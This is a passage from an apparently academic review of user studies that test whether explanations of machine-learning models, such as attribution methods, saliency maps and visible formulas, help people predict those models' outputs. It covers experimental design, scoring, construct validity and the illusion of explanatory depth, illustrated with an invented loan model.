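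Testing the same people twice keeps differences between individuals from affecting the comparison, but it also gives them practice. In the second round of Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and some may have noticed a pattern they had missed before. Hase and Bansal nonetheless attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. A group that went through both rounds without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from studying the examples again.

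In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues compared two groups that had both taken an initial test. Participants first judged by intuition whether each of ten people earned more than 50,000 dollars. One group then read a fixed report about a model that made the same kind of judgement, while the other chose questions to ask a chatbot. Finally, both groups predicted the model's outputs for the same ten people. The groups' initial judgements had been about equally good, so a later difference between the groups was probably due to the form of the explanations.

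### Keeping participants from scoring without understanding

If a test reuses items whose explanations participants have seen, they may remember the outputs rather than work them out. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested participants on such items. New items prevent this, but they can be too unfamiliar. In a pilot study with 80 students, Mindlin and colleagues chose test cases at random during the learning phase, and the cases differed so much from the examples that students couldn't apply what they had learned. For the main study, they created test cases by changing one to three features of the examples. This makes the test fairer to learners but less demanding, since someone can know how the model treats one applicant and others like her without knowing how it treats anyone else.

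People can also predict a good model's outputs by solving the task themselves. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was right about 81 per cent of the time, so a participant who ignored the model and judged each review herself would agree with it on about 81 per cent of a random sample. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal tested participants on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, which reduced the strategy's expected score to 50 per cent. Baer and colleagues instead used artificial curves that nobody has any prior knowledge of. Such a design can't show how people combine an explanation with what they already know.

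Some explanations reveal the model's output. The version of LIME that Hase and Bansal tested includes a predicted probability, so anyone who sees it next to a test item can tell the answer. Removing that number may not be enough. If the attribution for a loan application gives low income a large score against approval, a participant can guess "refuse" without knowing what the scores mean. The wording of a sentence that begins "you would have got the loan if" also reveals the refusal. Experimenters can avoid this problem by explaining only the learning examples, or by removing whatever identifies the output. Baer and colleagues' highlighting showed where on the curve the deciding feature was, but participants had to look at the curve to see whether it was a peak, which meant one class, or a valley, which meant the other.

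Hase and Bansal also required participants to answer every item. Without this requirement, an explanation that covers only a few cases can look excellent, because people skip the others. A loan officer who knows that the income-and-debt surrogate doesn't apply to long-term residents could skip them and get everything else right. If he has to answer and tosses a coin for long-term residents, he will score about 95 per cent. A colleague who trusts the surrogate for everyone will score 94. Their scores hardly differ, although only the first officer knows which cases he can't predict. The experimenter could distinguish the two by asking how sure they are of each answer.

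Online participants sometimes click through a study for the money, so researchers exclude those who seem inattentive. Mindlin and colleagues gave each person in their dataset a random "work life balance" value, which the explanations always presented as unimportant. They excluded participants who later cited it as a reason for their predictions. This and other checks left 107 of 200 participants. But a participant who read the explanations carefully might still cite work-life balance because she misunderstood them, and excluding her makes the explanations look better than they are.

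### From answers to a score

The basic score for an explanation is a difference:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If people predict 65 per cent of outputs without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the gain is 15 percentage points.

The experimenter has to decide what counts as a correct answer. *Rules or Weights?* allows a prediction to match either the AI model or the simpler model that explains it. An officer who perfectly follows the loan surrogate agrees with it every time and with the loan model 94 per cent of the time. His agreement with the surrogate shows that he has understood the explanation, but only his agreement with the loan model is evidence that he has understood the model itself.

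Chance level is the average score from guessing. With two equally common answers it is 50 per cent, but individual guessers can score much higher. A guesser has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right, so on average one guesser in a group of 50 will do so. Researchers therefore usually compare groups.

The size of a group limits how small a difference researchers can detect. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people in each group and assumed that scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. For two groups of n people whose scores have standard deviation s, the smallest difference that they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

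2.49 × s × √(2/n)

when they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and look for a difference in one direction. With 50 people this comes to 8.6 points. To detect half that difference they would need four times as many people. Asking each person more questions helps less than it seems to, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by treating both the people and the items as samples when they estimated their uncertainty.

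Items also differ in difficulty. Mindlin and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, which in its simplest form assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the person's ability and d the item's difficulty. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If everybody answers the same items, this formula ranks people in the same order as a plain count of correct answers, so it is most useful when different people get different items.

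A study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a bank wants to replace a long explanation with a short one, and would accept a loss of less than ten points. Baer and colleagues use the same margin, which is two extra mistakes in 20 trials. They test whether there is any loss, and use a non-inferiority test to check whether they can rule out a loss as large as the margin. The table shows the four possible verdicts, using invented results.

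| Change in accuracy (90 per cent confidence interval) | Any loss detected? | Ten-point loss ruled out? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 to −4 points | Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| −7 to −1 points | Yes | Yes | Small but detectable |
| −5 to +3 points | No | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| −15 to +2 points | No | No | Inconclusive |

The label "meaningful reduction" is a little strong, since the true loss in the first row could be only five points. The bank could safely switch to the short explanation in the second or third case, but it would need more participants in the fourth.

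### How the choice of items decides the loan test

On random applicants, the officer who follows the surrogate scores 40 points higher than someone who always answers "refuse", because the model refuses only 54 per cent of them.

If half the items are about long-term residents, the officer's score falls to 70 per cent, as does the surrogate's fidelity. The model approves 40 per cent of the newcomers and all the long-term residents in this test, so a person who always answers "approve" also scores 70. By this measure the officer has learned nothing from the surrogate, even though he knows as much as he did when his score was higher.

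The choice of items can also reverse a comparison between two explanations. Suppose another surrogate keeps only the other half of the model's rule and approves only people with ten years at one address. The table adds a third test with 40 items, made up of 20 refusals, 10 approvals of newcomers with high incomes and low debts, and 10 approvals of long-term residents who fail the income and debt conditions.

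| What the participant goes by | Random applicants | Half long-term residents | Balanced 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's full rule | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Income and debt only | 94 per cent | 70 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Ten years at one address only | 64 per cent | 80 per cent | 75 per cent |
| The best single answer for every item | 54 per cent ("refuse") | 70 per cent ("approve") | 50 per cent (either) |

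A researcher who preferred the income-and-debt surrogate could show that it was far better by testing people on random applicants, and a rival could show the opposite by using the balanced items. Both would be reporting accurate numbers. Random applicants are the right choice if the claim is that officers will predict most of their daily cases. The balanced items are better for testing whether people know both ways to get a loan. Reporting separate scores for newcomers and long-term residents would let readers see the difference.

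What-if items raise the same problem. Consider a refused applicant with an income of 30,000, debt of 5,000 and nine years at her address. The model would approve her if she had been there for ten, but the officer who goes by income and debt will say "refuse". He is wrong about every item of this kind but right about any change to a newcomer's income or debt. On a test of 20 items drawn from these two kinds, he would score 100 per cent if none were of the first kind, 75 if five were and zero if all were. A test made up only of items of the first kind would also let a participant get full marks by always answering "approve". It should include extra years that don't change the decision, such as an increase from four to five.

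### Testing the length and form of rules

Experimenters can use the same tasks to compare different ways of writing an explanation. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote sets of rules by hand, like those a machine might learn, and varied their length and form. They made the rules about aliens to keep out prior knowledge. In one setting a system recommended meals to suit each alien's preferences, and in the other it recommended medicines. A rule might be that an alien who is laughing at the weekend wants grains, and a dictionary on the screen listed bagels, rice and pasta as grains.

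Participants did three tasks with the rules in front of them. For simulation, they chose a meal or medicine that fitted the rules. For verification, they said whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. For the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, compares this last task to checking whether a model would have treated a person of another race or gender the same way.

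Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, three in each setting. In each setting, one experiment varied the number of rules (two, five or ten) and the length of their conclusions. Another introduced one, three or five new concepts, either naming and defining each one or writing it out in full wherever it was needed. The third varied how often the same condition appeared. They recruited 150 people for each experiment but kept only the 52 to 70 who did well enough on practice questions.

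New concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds overall, while longer rules added about ten. Repeated conditions added a few seconds at most, and Lage and colleagues could not establish that they had any effect. This ranking was the same for meals and medicines and across the three tasks. Engineers had worked to reduce repetition, but they might have done better to avoid new terms.

More surprisingly, people were faster when a concept was written out inside a long rule than when it had a name and a definition. For the loan model, this suggests that "income of at least 40,000 and debt of at most 10,000" may be quicker to use than a defined term such as "solvent". But each question was about a different alien, so participants couldn't get used to a definition. An officer who handles a hundred applications a week might learn what "solvent" means on the first day and save time after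 that.

The form of the rules had no clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think people took longer over hard rules to avoid mistakes. If they had recorded only accuracy, they might have concluded that form doesn't matter. People made more mistakes on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, and in the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer the counterfactual ones. They probably had to work out the original answer before they could tell whether it would change. Scores from different tasks are therefore not comparable, even when the explanation is the same.

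### Construct validity

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is meant to measure. A test of understanding is less valid if something other than understanding affects the score, or if the test leaves out part of what understanding involves.

Lage and colleagues' participants could answer every question by looking up the right rule on the screen. They didn't have to remember anything about the system or know why it recommended rice. Sokol and Flach warn that a person can replicate a process without understanding it. They mention the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. The alien experiments are a good test of whether people can follow rules of a certain form, but a weaker test of whether they understand a model. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial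 intelligence* credits Doshi-Velez and Kim with the principle that an evaluation should match the claim it supports.

Hase and Bansal's forward test has almost the opposite weakness. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to predict, so a low score might be due to forgetting. This makes the test less suitable for officers, who get an explanation with every decision, than for auditors, who have to compare many cases.

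In Baer and colleagues' experiment, random movement sometimes hid the peak or valley in a curve, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly might not have scored 100 per cent. An experimenter can find the highest achievable score by telling an extra group the rule in plain words and giving them the same test. If this group also does badly, the problem is the test, not the explanations. Baer and colleagues accept that prediction is only one component of understanding, so they asked participants to describe the rule as well.

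Mindlin and colleagues measure only functional understanding, because deeper knowledge of how a model works is harder to measure. This is reasonable for lay users, but not for engineers who have to repair the model.

Lage and colleagues say that researchers still need to connect performance on these simple tasks with real work, such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model. A bank could do this by giving its officers a prediction test and then counting how many unfair refusals each catches over the following months. If the officers who scored best caught no more than the others, the test might be measuring the wrong ability.

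## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Explanations have helped people predict a model's outputs in some experiments and made no measurable difference in many others. The clearest gains range from about 5 to 20 percentage points and depend on the data, the form of the explanation and how simple the pattern behind the outputs is. A method that works well in one setting often fails in another.

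### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal used both forward and counterfactual simulation to compare five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, Decision Boundary, Prototype, and Composite. Anchor states a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output. Prototype shows a stock example that resembles the input, and Composite combines the other four methods.

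Hase and Bansal studied 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who took 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63 per cent of the model outputs for film reviews and 71 per cent for census records. LIME raised their accuracy on the census records by 11.3 points. Prototype raised it by 9.5 points on counterfactual questions across both kinds of data. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 7.4.

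The evidence for even the two successes is weak. With 20 comparisons, each carrying a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, we would expect about one apparent success even if none of the methods worked. Only about four people tested each method on each kind of data, so the true gain from LIME could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. Prototype is also itself a model, so the people who used it were predicting a different model from everyone else.

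An explanation can be accurate and still not help people predict what a model will do. In one of Hase and Bansal's test items, the classifier rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. They replaced a few words, including "bittersweet" with "teary", and asked people whether the rating would change. It did, but only 7 of the 13 answers from people with explanations were correct. Anchor had given the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for a positive rating, which didn't tell people how the classifier would rate the sentence without that word.

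Combining explanations did not fill such gaps. The Composite method included LIME, but it raised accuracy on the census records by only 0.3 points, compared with 11.3 for LIME alone. The difference may be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that more explanation is better. Participants still gave the Composite method some of the highest ratings.

### Seeing the formula of a price model

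If a model is simple enough, people can look at the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether this helps in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula that used either two facts about the apartment or eight. Some participants saw the formula, which added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only the resulting price. The two formulas gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment in the experiment, so the groups differed only in how the model looked to them.

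The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After studying ten apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-part formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-part formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, had the same result. Both formulas described the model completely and exactly, so their fidelity was perfect, but the longer one seems to have made the model harder to predict.

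Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added 700,000 dollars for the two extra bathrooms. People who saw the formula could see why the price was too high, but in the first two experiments they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it.

One possible reason is that participants had just worked out the model's inflated price and then stayed too close to it. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. But it returned in the fourth experiment, even though nobody had to guess the model's prediction first, so sticking to one's own guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants in the fourth experiment also saw a warning that the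 apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. But the fourth experiment used only a two-part formula, so "overload" is a strong word. The results fit equally well with the simpler idea that people looking at the formula paid less attention to the apartment. At a bank, an officer who knows the loan model's rule might predict every decision and still not question an approval for someone with twelve years at his address and enormous debts. The researchers suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model's, which the bank could easily try.

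Seeing the short formula did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments either, though on average they would have made smaller errors by accepting its predicted prices.

### Saliency maps for images

Image classifiers are too complex to write as a two-part formula, so researchers usually explain them with saliency maps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, participants could study 12 similar ones with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output, dividing the credit among the units in each layer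 until it reaches the pixels.

People with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, and people without them 55.1 per cent, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 71 per cent because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures. Participants were worst at predicting the network's errors, which are what an auditor most needs to foresee. They did well on pictures in which the network correctly found the animal (79 per cent), but worse than chance when it reported an animal that wasn't there (47 per cent) or missed one that was (37 per cent). They expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on only 43 per cent of this selection.

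The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked which features the network was sensitive to, 84 per cent of the features named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 per cent for people without maps. Noticing these features is useful if the network relies on them. But a map cannot highlight properties of the whole picture, such as contrast and brightness, and Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that people with maps will forget about them.

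*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reported a test in which fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts had more influence on a model. They were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports much larger gains on some images. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 for each of three classifiers. The first, like the one in Fleisher's example, distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes often enough that half the experiment's pictures could be ones it misclassified.

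Each participant studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new pictures, and then repeated this twice with further examples. Six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method while they studied, but not during the tests. A seventh group saw no maps, and an eighth saw maps that marked visually striking parts of the picture and were unrelated to the classifier. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests for four of the eight groups.

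| Classifier | No map | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Map unrelated to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62 per cent | 74 per cent | 82 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Leaves | 75 per cent | 85 per cent | 83 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Foxes | 60 per cent | 56 per cent | 54 per cent | 56 per cent |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, gave people an advantage of about 20 points on the huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many slightly altered copies of a picture, was the only method with a statistically significant benefit on both that task and the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. The unrelated maps helped people little or not at all, so the gains from the real maps can't be due to participants paying more attention when they had something extra to look at.

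Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because, like the map that highlighted a young adult's teeth, they show where the classifier's evidence is but not what it is. With the huskies and wolves, the location was nearly enough, since anyone who sees the background highlighted can guess that snow is the cue. To test this idea, the researchers used a program to estimate how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person. The maps helped less when the estimated similarity was higher. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three classifiers that also differ in other ways. The husky classifier relied on one crude cue, for example, and nobody knows how many cues the fox classifier relied on.

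The loan applicant could face the same limit. If an attribution gives a high score to her time at her address, she knows which feature to examine, but not that the model's threshold is ten years.

### How much could a saliency map achieve?

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to estimate how much any saliency map could help people with experience in machine learning. Participants had to say which of two detectors of buses and trains was more likely to be right about a picture, or whether blurring part of a picture would change a detector's output. The study tested SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an artificial "oracle" map, whose highlighting followed simple rules and nearly gave away the answer.

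Without explanations, people were right 68 per cent of the time about the detectors and 57 per cent of the time about the blurring. When they saw the oracle map during the test, they scored 76 and 68 per cent. Im and colleagues could not rule out that these differences were due to chance, but they warn that their sample was small. A gain of 11 points would be useful, so the study is weak evidence that saliency maps don't help. It provides stronger evidence that people find even simple maps hard to read, because participants interpreted the oracle map in widely different ways.

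People who saw SmoothGrad's maps only while learning chose the right detector 80 per cent of the time, but people who also had the maps during the test did so only 49 per cent of the time. Neither figure differs enough from the 68 per cent baseline to meet Im and colleagues' strict standard, although the second comes close. Participants' comments suggest that maps might do harm because people who have a map to interpret stop using what they have learned about the model. Those who had maps only while learning often mentioned comparing a picture with similar examples, while those who had them throughout mostly described how they read each map.

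Maps also seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern in the blurring task. If the detector had found no bus or train in the original picture, it didn't find one in the blurred picture either. Of the participants without explanations, 83 per cent mentioned this, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. In the detector task, by contrast, people with oracle maps were more likely than others to notice that one detector mistook cars for buses and trains. Like the formula for apartment prices, a map draws attention to some things and away from others, so its value depends on whether it highlights the right ones.

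*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, concludes that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed them. One of these was just a number showing how confident the AI was. In one study it covers, people who saw this number agreed with the AI more when it was more confident, as they should, but people who saw maps did not. In another, on medical diagnosis, accuracy improved when people saw maps together with the AI's predictions and confidence scores, but not when they saw maps alone, so the predictions and scores may account for all of the improvement.

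### Letting people ask questions

Unlike in the studies described so far, some participants in Mindlin and colleagues' study chose their own explanations. One group received a fixed report with all the available explanations of an income model, while the other used a chatbot and picked questions from a list. The chatbot group could ask, for example, which attributes most influenced a prediction, or what would happen if only one attribute changed.

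In a study by Mindlin and colleagues, people who asked questions in a chat were better at predicting the model afterwards than people who got all the information at once. The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen person from the chat group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65 per cent of the time. This moderate advantage is notable because the chat group could not have seen more information than the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they *thought* they understood the model.

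Within the chat group, people who asked more questions about particular attributes tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The highest scorers asked much more often than the lowest scorers what would happen if one attribute changed. Páez and Grimm would expect this result, since these are what-if questions. But keen participants may have both asked more questions and learned more from everything they read. To test whether the questions themselves helped, an experimenter would have to assign people at random to ask about particular attributes. Oddly, both high and low scorers rated the explanations about particular attributes as the least useful.

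The experiment had no group without explanations, so it shows that the chat was better than the report, but not how much either helped. The chat also used fixed questions and prepared types of answer. Letting people type whatever they like might work better or might confuse them.

### Does higher fidelity bring more understanding?

Researchers often try to raise the fidelity of the explanation methods they develop, assuming that users will benefit. Colin and colleagues tested this assumption for their six attribution methods. They measured fidelity by how far the classifier's score fell when they deleted the pixels each map marked as most important.

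Methods with higher fidelity scores did not help people more. The relation was weak and, if anything, negative, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful on the husky-and-wolf and leaf tasks. Colin and colleagues also measured the maps' complexity by how far a standard image format could compress them. On the husky-and-wolf task, the simplest maps helped most. This is consistent with the case for idealisation, since people may learn more from a blurry map that highlights the background than from a precise one made of thousands of scattered dots.

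Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, also found that automatic scores for attribution maps were a poor guide to how well people did with the maps. However, they used a different measure, the accuracy of a person and an AI classifying pictures together. Maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar pictures from the training data. At telling dog breeds apart, people working with an AI and its maps did worse than the AI alone. According to Baer and colleagues, participants in this study often succeeded even when a map highlighted the wrong place, which suggests that they were recognising the objects for themselves.

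Baer and colleagues describe a third comparison, in which Kares and others evaluated three kinds of saliency map on everyday photographs. They used automatic fidelity measures, tests of what people could do with the maps, and people's opinions of them. Which kind of map came out best depended on which of these methods was used.

These studies are a good reason not to choose an explanation method by its fidelity score alone. They don't show that fidelity is irrelevant, because the methods they compared also differ in how detailed, smooth and easy to read their maps are. If the more faithful maps are also messier, the mess could hide a real benefit of fidelity. The differences in fidelity between popular methods are also often small, and their effects may be too slight for these studies to detect.

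An experimenter can avoid both problems by changing only how correct an explanation is. Baer and colleagues mention three earlier experiments in which people identified birds, recognised architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with the help of an AI. Deliberately wrong explanations made people less accurate. But these experiments compared right explanations with obviously wrong ones, and measured how well people did the task with the AI, not how well they could predict what the AI would do. A person could do worse because an obviously wrong explanation led her to ignore good advice, even if she understood the AI just as well.

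### Making an explanation wrong by degrees

Baer and colleagues' experiment, with 200 participants, is the most direct test so far of whether people understand a model less as its explanations become less correct. In the artificial curves they used, the peak or valley that determined the AI's decision took up 30 of 200 points. Random movement produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the highlighting to find the one that determined the decision.

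For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch of the curve, apart from some blurring and noise to make it look realistic. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighting sideways without otherwise changing its appearance, so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with the right stretch. The table shows how many of the AI's decisions people predicted, and how many people could say afterwards that the AI relied on local peaks and valleys.

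| Correctness of the highlighting | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 51 | 69.0 per cent | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85 per cent | 51 | 62.5 per cent | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70 per cent | 50 | 54.4 per cent | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55 per cent | 48 | 52.5 per cent | 12.5 points | 2 |

People with 70 per cent correct highlighting scored about 15 points lower than people with fully correct highlighting, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. When correctness dropped from 100 to 85 per cent, the average score fell by 6.6 points, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it is worth improving an explanation from 85 to 100 per cent. Slightly more people named the right feature at 85 per cent than at 100 per cent.

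People's accuracy hardly changed between 70 and 55 per cent correct highlighting, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of ten points or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make little difference. But guessing gives 50 per cent in this test, and people with 70 per cent correct highlighting were already close to that, so their scores had almost no room to fall. Above 70 per cent, the averages look like a steady decline. The group at 85 per cent scored 62.5, close to the midpoint (61.7) between the scores at 100 per cent (69.0) and 70 per cent (54.4). A steady decline to chance level fits the results as well as a threshold does. Baer and colleagues recognise that more groups between 70 and 100 per cent would help to settle the matter. An easier task, in which scores start higher, would also help.

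It is also surprising that a shift of 30 per cent did so much damage, because the peak was 30 points wide and the highlighting, off by only nine points, still covered most of it. Someone who already knew that peaks and valleys mattered could probably have coped. But the participants had to discover the rule from 20 examples, and the misplaced highlighting may have made it hard to find. If so, errors in an explanation would matter more to people who are still learning about a model than to people who know it well. Baer and colleagues did not test this, but they could by telling one group the rule before showing them the same imperfect highlighting.

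### Why fully correct explanations failed half the participants

Few of the people who received fully correct highlighting scored near their group's average of 69 per cent. Twenty-three of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test items right, which a guesser would do less than one time in a hundred. Many of the others scored near chance. When the highlighting was 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody scored above 75 per cent. Errors in the explanation therefore reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

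Those who succeeded probably learned early in training. Average accuracy during training was reliably above chance by the seventh example in the group with fully correct highlighting, but never in the other groups.

Even correct highlighting leaves people to work out what is special about the highlighted part. Colin and colleagues blamed this gap between "where" and "what" for their result with the foxes. Some people may not have realised that they had to look beneath the colours. Across the four groups, 23 participants described the AI's pattern only in terms of the highlighting and never mentioned the shape of the curve. A sentence telling them to look at the shape of the highlighted part might have helped them more than any improvement in fidelity.

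Only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct highlighting named the right feature. Twelve of these scored at least 80 per cent, so people who could state the rule could usually use it. But 11 of the 23 high scorers named the wrong feature or said they had found no pattern. They may have learned something useful that they could not put into words, or learned to use the highlighting without working out what the AI did. A single written answer isn't enough to tell which.

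People's opinions of their own understanding varied less than their scores. With fully correct highlighting, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Forty per cent of those with 70 per cent correct highlighting and 37 per cent of those with 55 per cent also agreed, although both groups did little better than guessing. Correlations between ratings of the explanations and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 when the highlighting was fully correct, but most were close to zero in the other groups.

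### From artificial curves to trained models

Baer and colleagues made up the rule, generated the curves to fit it, and presented the answers as the decisions of an AI. Because there was no trained model, they could set the correctness of the highlighting exactly, which nobody can do for a real network whose reasons are unknown. For the same reason, their percentages can't be applied to other explanations. Their 85 per cent is the share of the highlighting that falls in the right place, while the loan surrogate's 94 per cent is the share of applicants for whom it agrees with the model. Neither figure measures how an explanation would do when someone deletes the pixels it marks as important.

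Real explanations also go wrong in other ways. A saliency map may have errors scattered across the picture, or it may leave out the same important feature every time, as LIME would if none of its samples included a long enough stay at one address. A consistent error might be worse than a random one, because people could learn it as part of the rule. The experiment also had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether a 70 per cent correct explanation makes people's predictions worse than no explanation would, or just doesn't help.

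The AI in the experiment was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the curves. Real models make mistakes, so an explanation can be correct about the model but wrong about the world. Suppose the loan network had accidentally learned to approve people whose postcodes end in an even number. A sensible loan officer might not believe a faithful explanation that described this rule. An unfaithful explanation based only on income and debt would seem much more reasonable to her but give her a false picture of the model. Baer and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the AI and of its explanations separately, to see whether people notice when an accurate explanation describes a bad rule.

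## Does a good score, or a feeling of understanding, show that a person understands?

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, well over a third of the people with badly misplaced highlighting said they understood the AI, although they could barely predict its decisions. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong rule. So neither a high score nor a person's claim to understand is enough to show that they do.

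### Why people think they understand

The philosopher J. D. Trout argues that the feeling of having understood is a poor sign that an explanation is good, because biases such as overconfidence can produce the same feeling. Ylikoski likewise thinks people's feeling of understanding often doesn't match what they understand. He regards understanding as an ability, so in his view the mistake is to feel able to do something one can't do. He suspects that scientists make this mistake too, and he draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and others.

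Leonid Rozenblit and Keil published the best-known of these experiments in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
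4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something works. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is larger for causal mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots or ways of cooking pasta, so it isn't just general overconfidence. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

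It is less clear what a fall in the ratings measures. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that people also lower their ratings of how well they understand one phenomenon after trying to explain an unrelated one. Someone who struggles to explain a zip may become more modest about their understanding in general. An evaluator could use an explanation exercise to make loan officers more cautious, but couldn't treat the size of the fall as a measure of what the officers don't know about the loan model.

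Some of the illusion may also come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who rate how well they understand a device may be rating how well they can use it. Similarly, an officer who agrees that he understands how the loan model works may mean that he can read its screen.

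Easy access to answers could make people overestimate their understanding even more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly believe they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI. An officer who can get an explanation of any decision might make this mistake about the loan model, and would notice only when he had to judge a case without an explanation.

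### The illusion with a model of loan defaults

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether explanations of a learned model produce the same illusion. They had reason to expect it, because people who can name the parts of a thing tend to think they know how the parts work together, and a feature attribution gives readers a list of named parts with a score for each.

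The model estimated a borrower's risk of missing a payment from seven facts about the borrower, combining the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with each fact shaded red if it raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered it. The shading came from Shapley values, an attribution method based on game theory that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the facts. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by seven percentage points from an average of 32 per cent. Participants could also load other requests or invent their own and see what the model predicted.

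A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 took part online without a moderator. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing in writing how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
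| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
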